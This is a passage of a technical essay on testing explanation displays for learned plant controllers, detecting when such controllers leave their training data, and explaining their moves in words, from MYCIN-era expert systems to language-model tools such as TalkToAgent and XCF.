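All three readings are 1 and their baselines are 0, so the move is 1.5. One explanation names $A$ and another names $F$. If we set every reading except the named one to its baseline, the move is 1 with $A$ and 0.5 with $F$, so $A$ seems the better explanation. If we set only the named reading to its baseline, the move stays at 1.5 without $A$, because $B$ takes its place, but drops to 1 without $F$, so $F$ seems better. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever designs a test has to specify which comparisons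 it makes, how it scores each one and how it combines the scores, and should justify those choices by the setting. In a control room, the natural comparison is a change that could happen on the plant.

### A test for a plant controller

Engineers could test an explanation display in six steps:

1. Turn each explanation into a prediction that can fail. "Tank 3 matters" is too vague, but "if tank 3 were 1 cm higher, pump 1 would run 0.4 volts lower" is testable.
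2. Change the reading that the display calls important, run a copy of the policy and compare its move with the prediction.
3. Do the same with a reading that the display calls unimportant.
4. Keep every changed state physically possible.
5. Repeat the test in closed loop, with the controller running a simulated plant that responds to its moves.
6. Report the error rate separately for each operating region.

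Shapley bars can be misread at the first step. In the earlier example, $f=2T+3P+TP$ with $T=1$ and $P=2$, the temperature's credit was 3. Setting the temperature back to its baseline of 0 lowers the move from 10 to 6, a change of 4. The credit is correct, but an operator would be wrong to read it as "without this, the move would be 3 smaller". Displaying the 4 would be simpler.

In the four-tank system, tank 3 is above tank 1 and tank 4 is above tank 2. Pump 1 feeds tanks 1 and 4, and pump 2 feeds tanks 2 and 3. The numbers from here on are invented for illustration. At one moment, the display indicates that each extra centimetre in tank 3 would lower pump 1's voltage by 0.4 volts and that tank 4 has no effect on pump 1. The engineers accept an error of up to 0.2 volts.

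| Change | Predicted effect on pump 1 | Actual effect | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 3 up 1 cm | −0.4 V | −0.35 V | Yes |
| Tank 4 up 1 cm | 0 V | −0.05 V | Yes |
| Tank 3 up 3 cm | −1.2 V | −0.5 V | No |
| Tank 4 up 3 cm | 0 V | −0.9 V | No |

A standard measure called infidelity, one of those that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, averages the squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\left(\phi\cdot\delta-\left[\pi(s+\delta)-\pi(s)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

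Here $\delta$ is a change in the readings, $\phi$ is the predicted effect per unit of change, and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's move in state $s$. The result is 0.0025 for the two small changes and 0.65 for the two large ones. The explanation is accurate only for small changes, so the screen should show the range over which it holds.

Changing one reading and leaving the rest alone can describe an unintended event or an impossible state. The policy receives both the level in tank 1 and that level's error from its setpoint, so raising the level by 1 cm without changing the error implies that the setpoint also rose by 1 cm. Similarly, tank 3 can't be nearly full if pump 2 has hardly run for ten minutes. It is usually safer to change a cause in the simulator, such as a partly blocked drain, and let the simulator calculate the readings. Bezold and colleagues built extreme states that were not in the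 training data. Such states help show where the policy switches a compressor on, but an explanation that is wrong only in impossible states may never mislead anyone.

The closed-loop test can give a different answer. Suppose someone adds 1 cm of water to tank 4. Pump 1 hardly reacts at first, as the display predicted. Then the water drains into tank 2, and the policy slows pump 2. Less water reaches tank 3 and then tank 1, and two minutes later pump 1 is running 0.5 volts higher. The statement "Tank 4 has no effect on pump 1" was roughly true of a single move, but an operator would probably take it to cover the next few minutes as well, and over that time it was false.

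Engineers can test whether the policy uses the tank 4 reading itself by freezing the reading in the simulator without interfering with the water. Real transmitters sometimes stick, so the test is realistic and also shows how the controller would cope with that failure. Its result depends on the simulator's accuracy, whereas the single-move test needs only the policy.

Finally, the engineers count the wrong predictions by region:

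| Operating region | Predictions tested | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels near their setpoints | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| During a setpoint change | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| An upper tank nearly full or empty | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The overall rate doesn't show how high the error rate is in the weakest region, just as overall agreement between a network and its copy doesn't show where they agree least. Twenty tests are too few to measure that region reliably. Even if none of the 20 had failed, the true error rate could still have been as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure.

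### Is a simplified explanation good enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation approximates and loses information. They propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for some inputs. For example, a metro map distorts distances but keeps the stations in the right order, so it is useful for taking the train but not for walking.

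An explanation display can be simplified in the same way if it keeps what the operator relies on. If the operator only wants to know which way a pump will move, a prediction of −0.4 volts is good enough when the true value is −0.35, but not when it is +0.35.

Better results for the user don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though none of the highlights would show what the system based its answer on. If a plant display's bars happened to look strange whenever the controller was performing poorly, the display might make a good alarm, and engineers should then label and test it as one.

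A simplified explanation is most dangerous when the operator takes over, because the operator then uses it to run the plant rather than to predict the controller. In the example, the display left out tank 4. If the level in tank 4 had been 3 cm higher, the policy would have cut pump 1 by 0.9 volts. An operator who had learned from the display that tank 4 didn't matter would leave pump 1 unchanged, and the extra water would end up in tank 2.

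Takeovers also tend to happen where the explanation is worst. Suppose 10% of them begin near the setpoints, 30% during a setpoint change and 60% with an upper tank nearly full or empty. The chance that a given prediction is wrong at takeover is then

$$0.1\times3\%+0.3\times15\%+0.6\times45\%\approx32\%$$

compared with 4.8% overall. In the third region, the display should hide the explanation and show the measured levels and their distance from the limits.

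## Can a display warn that the controller is outside its training data?

To hide explanations in states where they are usually wrong, the computer has to detect those states as they occur. The same check could warn the operator about the controller itself, because its actions are also least reliable in states where it had little training. Bezold and colleagues list sensitivity to shifts away from the training data among the concerns that keep reinforcement learning out of industrial control.

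### Noise and ignorance

A prediction about a plant can be uncertain because of noise or because there is too little data about the present conditions. Noise, such as a flickering flow reading or hourly swings in demand, causes aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data engineers collect. Too little data causes epistemic uncertainty, which engineers can reduce by collecting more under those conditions. An operator has reason to keep a wider margin from the limits when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and to watch the controller closely or take over when it is epistemic.

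A policy's output doesn't show whether a state is noisy or far from the training data. The network computes a voltage, say 6.2, by passing the readings through fixed weights and curves. In a noisy but familiar state, training has averaged over the noise, so the voltage doesn't show the spread. In a state far from the training data, the network extends whatever curve fitted the nearest examples. The screen shows 6.2 volts in both cases. Soft actor-critic, the method behind the four-tank controller, does compute a spread for each move, but that spread reflects how much random variation training encouraged. The same network computes both the spread and the move, so in an unfamiliar state the spread is no more reliable than the move.

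### Disagreement among networks

One remedy is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points. Where they had plenty of data they should give similar answers, and elsewhere they are free to differ. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a future reward with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2,\qquad \text{ignorance}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

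Suppose that five networks predict 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0, each with a variance of 4. The noise is 4 and the ignorance is 0.004. In another state they predict 6, 14, 9, 17 and 4, again each with a variance of 4. The average and the noise are unchanged, but the ignorance is 23.6. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same split to whole distributions of predicted reward.

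Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because five networks trained on the same faulty simulator can all be wrong. The score also depends only on the networks' inputs, so it stays low if a heat exchanger fouls while every reading remains in its usual range.

### Distance and residual charts

Process engineers had a way to measure unfamiliarity long before learned controllers. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, traces the standard procedure to the early 1990s. Engineers collect data from a period of normal running and use principal component analysis to find the few patterns in which the readings usually vary together. Two charts then track each new set of readings. The T-squared chart measures how far the plant has moved along the usual patterns:

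$$T^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

where $z$ is the present position along the patterns, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $z$ in normal running. The residual chart, or squared prediction error (SPE), adds up the squares of whatever the patterns cannot reproduce.

Suppose the two thermometers on one pipe now have a little independent noise. Their scaled readings each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The only pattern kept is that both readings rise together.

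| Readings of $A$ and $B$ | $T^2$ | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

If the data follow a bell curve, $T^2$ exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time, so the second row means that the pipe is unusually hot. In the third row, neither thermometer is far from normal, but SPE is 45 times its usual average because the two readings differ much more than usual. An operator would look for a process change in the second case and a broken instrument in the third, so the two charts are more useful than one combined score.

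$T^2$ assumes that normal data form a single oval cloud. Data from a plant with two product grades form two clouds, and the empty space between them can be closer to the overall average than either cloud is. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids that problem.

Neither chart compares what the plant did with what it should have done. For that, a model predicts the next readings from the present ones and the controller's move, and the computer tracks the error. When the error grows slowly, a cumulative sum (CUSUM) can catch it:

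$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the error, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance. With $\nu=1$ and $k=0.5$, an error that settles at 2 adds 0.5 to the sum at each step. The sum reaches an alarm level of 5 after ten steps, even though no single error stands out.

### A threshold with a guarantee

All these methods produce scores, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger a warning. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data. Engineers take $n$ scores from normal running that they didn't use to build the detector, and sort them. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

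$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) sets out. With 999 scores and $\alpha=1\%$, that is the 990th. A new normal score then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, whatever the shape of the data and, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out, largely regardless of which detector produced the scores. Engineers can do the same with forecast errors. The 990th smallest error then gives the half-width of a band that contains the next measurement at least 99% of the time, which is called its coverage.

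The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means the old and new scores must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a statistical version of a stable, in-control process. Drift in the plant violates this assumption. If normal scores follow a bell curve and fouling raises their average by one standard deviation, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate gives false alarms 9% of the time. Drift also lowers the forecast band's coverage below its stated level.

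Engineers can recalibrate the detector's threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives past scores different weights, so recent ones can count for more. But if the plant is slowly deteriorating and the threshold adapts to it, the deterioration will count as normal. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) keeps a guarantee under a shift in the data, but it assumes a maximum size for that shift. Few plant engineers could state that maximum with confidence. No version of the guarantee limits how many real problems the detector misses.

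### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

An optimizer searches for operating points that are more profitable than the present one, and some of them will be new. For example, if unusually cold river water lets a refinery condense more vapour, the controller might raise the feed to a rate the plant has never run. $T^2$ would be high, but the controller would be right to raise the feed, because profit would increase and every variable would stay within its limits.

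The opposite case is a pressure transmitter that sends its readings late. The plant really produced each value, so the state looks familiar while the controller reacts to a situation that has passed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on faults in a simulated moon lander, including delayed readings. The best detector for that fault scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of faulty and normal steps.

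In Zhang's experiments on a simulated power network, distance detectors recognised unfamiliar days about as well as disagreement between neural networks did. But among those days, the distance scores had a correlation of about −0.2 with the reward the controller lost, so a greater distance was, if anything, a sign of less harm. For disagreement, the correlation was 0.61. This is a good reason to prefer disagreement if the warning is supposed to mean "this controller may do badly", though the evidence comes from one simulated power network.

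Engineers can also keep the optimizer within the conditions its training data covers. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, draw a boundary around the training data and make it a constraint. This is sensible when the model is poor outside its data. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, trained a hotel cooling policy on a simulator built from the building's records. They found that the policy kept leaving the conditions those records covered, and that every remedy that worked brought it back toward them. The drawback of such limits is that the controller would never find the cold-water operating point.

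### Fourteen false warnings a day

A detector that checks the plant every minute makes 1,440 checks a day. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it gives about 14 false warnings a day. If the controller leaves its training data once a month, the operator sees about 430 false warnings for each real episode, on top of the plant's ordinary alarms.

A higher threshold causes fewer false warnings but more missed faults. The table assumes that scores during normal operation follow a bell curve and that a fault raises them by three standard deviations.

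| False-alarm rate per check | False warnings per day | Chance that one check misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 9% |
| 1% | 14 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 54% |
| 0.01% | 1 a week | 76% |

Warning only after three high scores in a row is usually a better trade-off. If the checks were independent, the 1% detector would give a false warning about once in two years and would still catch the fault after five or six minutes on average. Real plant noise lasts longer than a minute, so false alarms come in clusters and the improvement is smaller. Five minutes may also be too long for a fast process like the compressed-air system.

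### Recent tests

Zhang reports the best figures. With 11 networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal episodes also flagged 5.8% of the normal ones. Each score covered a whole episode (one simulated day), so the result doesn't show whether a warning would have come in time to help.

Mittag and colleagues scored every step, which is closer to what an operator would see. These averages cover nine kinds of fault:

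| Detector | Normal steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty ones | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a learned model | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of the recent trend | 38% | 49 |
| Network disagreement | 64% | 132 |
| Distance from training data | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 81% | 146 |

Each detector's delay was measured using its own threshold, and a fault that never triggered a warning was counted as a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the run. The prediction-error detector was slow because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. Even a 38% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 550 false warnings a day on a plant checked every minute. Small faults were much harder to detect. To catch 95% of faulty steps, the same detector had to flag 70% of normal steps when a fault made the lander's movements 15% larger than normal, compared with 17%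 when the movements were 120% larger.

Results are also mixed on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for three decades. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports an average separation score of 0.77 over 20 faults. It notes that most studies leave out three faults widely regarded as undetectable, which makes their averages look better. In *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026), the SPE values of several older detectors were below the limit at many points after a fault had begun, so a warning light driven by them would have flickered.

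Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the same plant with three product mixes. A detector trained on all three missed 77.8% of the stress scenarios, because data from three products had widened the range it classified as normal. Separate detectors for each product missed none. But the scenarios used data from legitimate changeovers between products, so the separate detectors would presumably also give a warning at every planned changeover unless engineers suppressed it.

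*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing this warning for learned process models in control. Its model predictive controller ran a simulated district-heating network using a neural-network model. The $T^2$ statistic, computed from eight measures of performance and demand over 12-hour windows, crossed its limit after each of three changes: a supply temperature one degree too low, and two shifts in demand beyond the model's training range. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and adaptation of the controller began only after three days of violations. That delay suits an engineer planning a refit, but an operator would need the warning much sooner.

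The hardest evidence for vendors to answer comes from Blakely, who compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test facility. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.1%, the classical detectors caught every simulated case of six of the seven kinds of disturbance. Detection rates did not carry over to the real plant, although the ranking of the detectors partly did. Engineers could therefore use a simulator to choose a detector, but they should set its threshold on the plant and not rely on the simulator's detection rate.

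### What people do with a warning

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. In a driving-simulator study by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), drivers who could see how uncertain an automated car was took over faster when they had to. They trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

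False warnings can undo such gains. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms hurt students' overall performance on a monitoring task more than an aid prone to misses did. None of the participants in these studies ran a process plant, and the detector studies from 2025 and 2026 didn't test operators.

A number is the easiest warning to display, but also the easiest to misread. Raw disagreement between an ensemble's members has no natural scale, and Zhang had to set the threshold separately for every trained ensemble. A conformal score is better because it has a plain meaning, such as "1 normal reading in 200 is this unusual", but an operator could still misread that as a 99.5% chance that the controller is wrong.

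A band around the forecast shows the uncertainty in degrees or metres, next to the relevant limit. Steel schedulers studied by Laios did better with intervals than with single estimates. But the band's width doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from a lack of training data. Using a dark shade for noise and a lighter shade outside it for lack of training data would separate the two.

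A familiar/unfamiliar flag is quick to read during an upset, but it doesn't show how far the plant has moved from the training data. Operators will soon ignore a flag that appears 14 times a day. It would work better if it lit only after a delay and the display listed the readings that triggered it.

Automatic fallback doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning. In *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a laboratory robot switches to a rule-based controller when its networks disagree too much. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses distance from the training data to switch controllers on a particle accelerator. But the more often the fallback runs, the less benefit the learned controller provides. When Zhang set the threshold to miss 10% of the calibration states where the policy did badly, the fallback stepped in on 75.8%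 of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost. Accepting 20% misses lowered those figures to 61.5% and 88%. Real operation probably has fewer abnormal days than the test did, so the fallback would run less often.

Ali and colleagues base their fallback on the controller's results, not on whether conditions resemble its training data. Their software removes the learned controller when its measured violation rate reaches 60%, and readmits it only after at least five hours and a predicted violation rate below 40%. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching, but waiting for a 60% violation rate would be far too late for a chemical reactor. So far the controller has only given advice, and nobody has carried it out.

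Fallback with a notice seems the best of the four options where a second controller can keep the plant steady. The notice should show which controller is in charge and which readings triggered the change. At Yokkaichi the second controller is a person, so an automatic switch would leave that person controlling two valves without warning. The warning there has to come before the switch, while the AI is still keeping the column steady.

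## Can the controller's moves be explained in words?

Curves, bars and warning lights leave the operator to work out why the controller made a move. A computer could instead print the reason, such as "Pump 1 sped up because tank 2 is below its setpoint." Programs have printed such explanations since the 1970s. Producing them was easier for the early programs than it is for a learned controller, because people had already written the programs' knowledge down as statements.

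### Replaying the rules

The best-known early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its knowledge was a set of IF-THEN rules, and it worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could conclude an identity, checked what information they required, and searched for other rules that could supply it, asking the doctor when none could.

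The explanations started as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The research group then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, MYCIN built a tree of its goals and recorded under each goal the rules it had tried, whether each succeeded, and why any failed. The WHY command moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to the evidence for it. The rules were made from a library of 60 building blocks, each with its own English template, so the program could translate a new rule into English without anyone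 writing text for it.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to find the organism's category, along with three facts it has already established and Rule 037. Under that rule, if those facts hold and the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW the program established one of the three facts, and it cites Rule 027. For another fact, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

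These answers are accurate about the program because the printed rule is the one it ran. The decision trees described earlier share this advantage when they control the plant themselves.

### What a trace leaves out

A rule can accurately describe what a program did and still explain it poorly. Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule stops the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know that reason to decide whether a dangerous infection justifies breaking the rule.

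Operators also can't tell the reason for a rule such as "If the pressure drop across the column is high, cut the feed" just by reading it. The limit might prevent flooding, or it might protect a tray that somebody replaced years ago.

MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a doctor wanted to know why it considered one possibility before another, the true answer was often just the order of the rules.

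Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave slow and tentative reasons. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) was more cautious about justifications, calling them post-hoc design rationales that help people understand why someone wrote a rule but don't prove that the rule is right.

Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) made a similar criticism of a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program multiplied the dose by 0.75. Its explanation listed this step correctly but omitted the medical reason, that high calcium and digitalis can both cause dangerous heart rhythms. It also included a lot of bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons. When medical students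 and fellows tried the program in 1979, one asked why it wanted a temporary reduction. Swartout had to explain himself that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

The simplest fix, writing the reasons in advance and attaching them to the code, can produce false explanations when programmers change the code and forget to change the text. Swartout's XPLAIN avoided this by using a second program to write the adviser. That program started from medical facts and general principles, such as giving a patient less of a drug if something makes its harmful effects worse. XPLAIN recorded each step from principle to code, so it could look up the reason for any line.

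In reinforcement learning, a training program produces the controller by adjusting thousands of weights to raise a score, and it records no principle behind any of them. A trace of the finished network would be an accurate list of multiplications, but useless as an explanation. To explain the controller's moves in words, engineers first have to compute something about it, such as an attribution or a what-if simulation, and then describe the result.

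### Expert systems in the control room

Chemical companies built their own rule-based advisers in the 1980s. *Experiences Using Knowledge-Based Reasoning in Online Control Systems* (Stanley, 1991) describes several of them. Stanley worked for Gensym, which sold G2, software for building such systems, so his accounts of later successes with G2 are partly advertising. He is more candid about FALCON, which DuPont built without G2.

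FALCON diagnosed faults at a nylon plant in Texas, using about 650 rules and 31 measurements. In its first months it detected five of the six real faults that it was designed to recognise. Noise, sensor errors and odd process conditions also made it announce faults that didn't exist. Slowly drifting thermocouples caused particular trouble because they upset the energy balances that the rules relied on. The engineers had to filter the signals and hold back each announcement until FALCON had detected the fault repeatedly. It could diagnose only one failure at a time, and start-ups were difficult.

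Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues (1990) took a different approach at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Their prototype, OPAS, described in *Expert System Trains, Advises Process Operators*, stored the advice of experienced operators rather than a model of the equipment. In an example from a catalytic cracker, it read the oxygen, carbon dioxide and temperature in the regenerator, and the carbon left on the catalyst. It turned each value into a word, giving a pattern such as "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi", and looked for advice filed under that pattern.

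OPAS showed the operator a table of each variable's value, a one-word description of it, its limit and its trend. It gave advice only on request, with reasons. If nobody had written advice for the situation, OPAS reported that it had none, and the operator could add some. In this respect it is better than a neural network, which outputs a voltage in every state. But the reasons were prepared text, so their quality depended on the person who entered them. The prototype was also too slow to monitor any part of the plant that wasn't on the screen.

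The third system, EPAK, was an expert system that advised operators at Norway's largest paper mill. It rated the paper's quality and recommended changes for the operator to approve. It also predicted the effect of each recommendation, using a table of how strongly each setting affected each quality measure, and operators could test their own changes. Stanley reports that the prediction was very popular and did much to win acceptance. He also mentions better and faster decisions but gives no figures. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that a display helps, as Goillau's reactor tests showed. Still, the mill's operators liked the system's predictions of what would happen next, rather than a replay of its rules.

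These systems probably fell out of use mainly because of their cost. A G2 system for unattended desalination plants, with about 50 inputs and 50 outputs, took five person-years and needed 700 rules and 470 procedures. DuPont decided that FALCON's custom code cost too much to develop and maintain. Touchstone and colleagues complained that real-time expert systems needed powerful computers and "a cadre of talented people". Rules about a particular plant also go out of date when the plant changes, so someone has to notice when they no longer apply.

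Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019) later tried to combine plant rules with reinforcement learning in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures*. In their design, a planner uses rules such as "if the vaporizer's pressure rises, its controller closes the valve" to choose what to adjust, then prints its reasoning with the relevant passages from the manuals. A learned agent decides how far to adjust it. In a simulated vinyl acetate plant where the pressure of the ethylene feed suddenly rose to 120% of normal, the agent restored the vaporizer's pressure within a few minutes, while ordinary PID control had not done so after 30 minutes.

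The planner didn't exist yet, so the researchers did its work by hand. They left tests of the explanations with operators for later. Even a finished planner could explain only why the pressure controller's setpoint should change, not why the agent chose a particular value.

### TalkToAgent

TalkToAgent, the chat tool that Kim and colleagues built for the four tanks, drops the hand-written rules altogether. A person types a question in ordinary English, and a language model decides which calculation could answer it. The system has five "agents", which are copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with different instructions:

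- The coordinator chooses a tool and fills in its settings, such as the time and the pump.
- The coder writes any new code the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether the resulting simulation does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests corrections when the code fails, and the coder tries again, up to ten times.
- The explainer turns the resulting charts into a short answer.

The coordinator can choose a SHAP attribution, a decomposed value (the predicted reward split by objective and by time) or a what-if simulation. There are three kinds of what-if question:

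| Kind | Example | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "What if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?" | Holds that voltage for a set time |
| Behaviour | "Why not be more conservative?" | Rescales the controller's own moves |
| Policy | "Why not use an on-off controller?" | Writes a new controller and runs it |

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator ten times on 90 questions, 20 for each tool except the policy what-if, which had 10. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved behaviour questions such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have handled, so some of these mistakes were harmless. GPT-4.1 also filled in the settings correctly every time.

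That is a good result, but the researchers made up the questions, and an operator in the middle of an upset may type something much vaguer. When the coordinator chooses wrongly, the operator gets a correct answer to a different question, which is hard to notice. MYCIN used a simple protection against this: it printed its full interpretation of a WHY question before answering. A chat display could do the same.

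Writing code was harder than choosing a tool. On ten requests for a new controller, repeated seven times, the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often repeated the same error. The evaluator also caught controllers that ran but didn't follow the instructions. One error it flagged looks doubtful, though. It reported that pump 2 wasn't at 1.5 when the level in tank 4 was above 0.7, but the listed range for that level stops at 0.6. If the level never got that high, the evaluator may have flagged correct code.

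The explanations were tested least rigorously. Kim and colleagues read sample answers and judged them "accurate and intuitive". They didn't score the answers or show them to operators, and some answers in their supplement are questionable.

In one example, the user asks why the controller doesn't make the opposite moves, to limit the brief dip in $h_1$. As described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that those moves did shrink the dip. According to the printed answer, the opposite action "amplifies the inverse response" and makes both immediate and long-term control worse. The advice against those moves is right, since overall control did get worse, but the answer is wrong about the dip in $h_1$, which is what the user asked about.

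Another answer begins with the SHAP result that the error in $h_2$ contributed +5.8 to pump 1's move, then adds that the controller is adjusting pump 1 "to correct Tank 2's deviation". SHAP measures how much each input contributed to a move, not the move's purpose. That purpose is plausible, because pump 1 feeds the tank above tank 2, but it didn't come from the calculation. It probably came from the explainer's instructions, which describe the plant and tell the language model to relate the results to it. A reader can't tell which parts of the answer came from the calculation and which parts the language model added.

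The researchers also report in the supplement that its SHAP results differ slightly from those in the main paper because they had since corrected an error in the code. The same two inputs still ranked highest, but a reader could not have detected the error from the wording of an answer.

The wording of an explanation can also change from one run to the next, even with the same settings, though the charts stay the same. Operators on different shifts who ask about the same move could read different explanations.

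### From fuzzy rules to prose

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, give the language model rules to work from instead of charts. Their method copies the controller into fuzzy rules, in which a reading can be partly "low" and partly "medium". The computer samples states, records the controller's move in each, and fits rules of the form

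$$\text{IF } x_1 \text{ is low and } x_2 \text{ is high, THEN } u=a_0+a_1x_1+a_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings and $u$ is the move. The output is an average of all the rules, weighted by how well each one fits the present state. For the explanation, the computer replaces each formula with one typical move, and it also calculates an overall weight for each reading.

The rules can cover all states, one region or the neighbourhood of a single state. One language model selects the scope based on the user's question, and another turns the rules into a report. Two optional agents answer follow-up questions using only the report and check the log for problems such as a badly fitting copy.

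For explanations near a single state, the method can also run the copy in a simulated loop and adjust it until the system responds as it does under the real controller. This is useful because small errors in each move can add up. On a simulated inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a cart), a copy fitted only to local moves predicted those moves about 20 times more accurately than a copy fitted to all states, but it was no better at reproducing the pole's movement over time. Adding examples from all states to the fit cut the error in the pole's angle by about 86%, and the simulated-loop adjustment then cut the remaining error by about 65%.

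The pendulum was an easy case, since its controller was made of fuzzy rules. Yin and colleagues also tried a harder one, a wheeled robot that had learned to drive around obstacles by reinforcement learning. There the rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME, but a report based on the rules would still miss at least a fifth of the variation. The rules also described only the size of the difference in speed between the two wheels, so they couldn't explain why the robot turned left instead of right.

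Putting the rules into prose adds further problems. For the pendulum, GPT-5.2 received nine rules and wrote a paragraph that mostly follows them. The paragraph correctly describes the controller as reacting more to the pole's speed than to its angle. But it also describes the controller as "pushing right or left" according to whether the pole leans negatively or positively. The rules contain only positive and negative forces, and they give a negative force for a negative lean, so this description is correct only if negative means right. An engineer would probably not be bothered by this, but a sentence that reverses the direction of a valve could be dangerous in a control room.

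In the paper's "simulated user experiments", the researchers describe how an imaginary engineer might use the reports. No published study has tested XCF or TalkToAgent with plant operators.

### Industrial copilots

Automation companies sell language-model assistants under the name "copilot". One of the first was the Industrial Copilot that Siemens and Microsoft announced in 2023, initially to help engineers write and debug automation code. The name covers several different jobs, and how well an assistant can explain a controller's moves depends on what it can read.

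An assistant that reads manuals and procedures can find the page on restarting a compressor. If it also reads alarms and trends, it can summarise what has happened since midnight. Neither can explain a learned controller's move, because the reason isn't in the manual or the alarm list. For that, the assistant needs to be able to run the controller, as TalkToAgent does. Asking it what the controller would do if the feed were five degrees warmer is one way to test this, because any number it gives without running the policy or the MPC is a guess.

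Field results need equally careful interpretation. A copilot that halved the time operators spend looking for procedures would be useful, but the time saved would not be evidence that they understand the controller any better.

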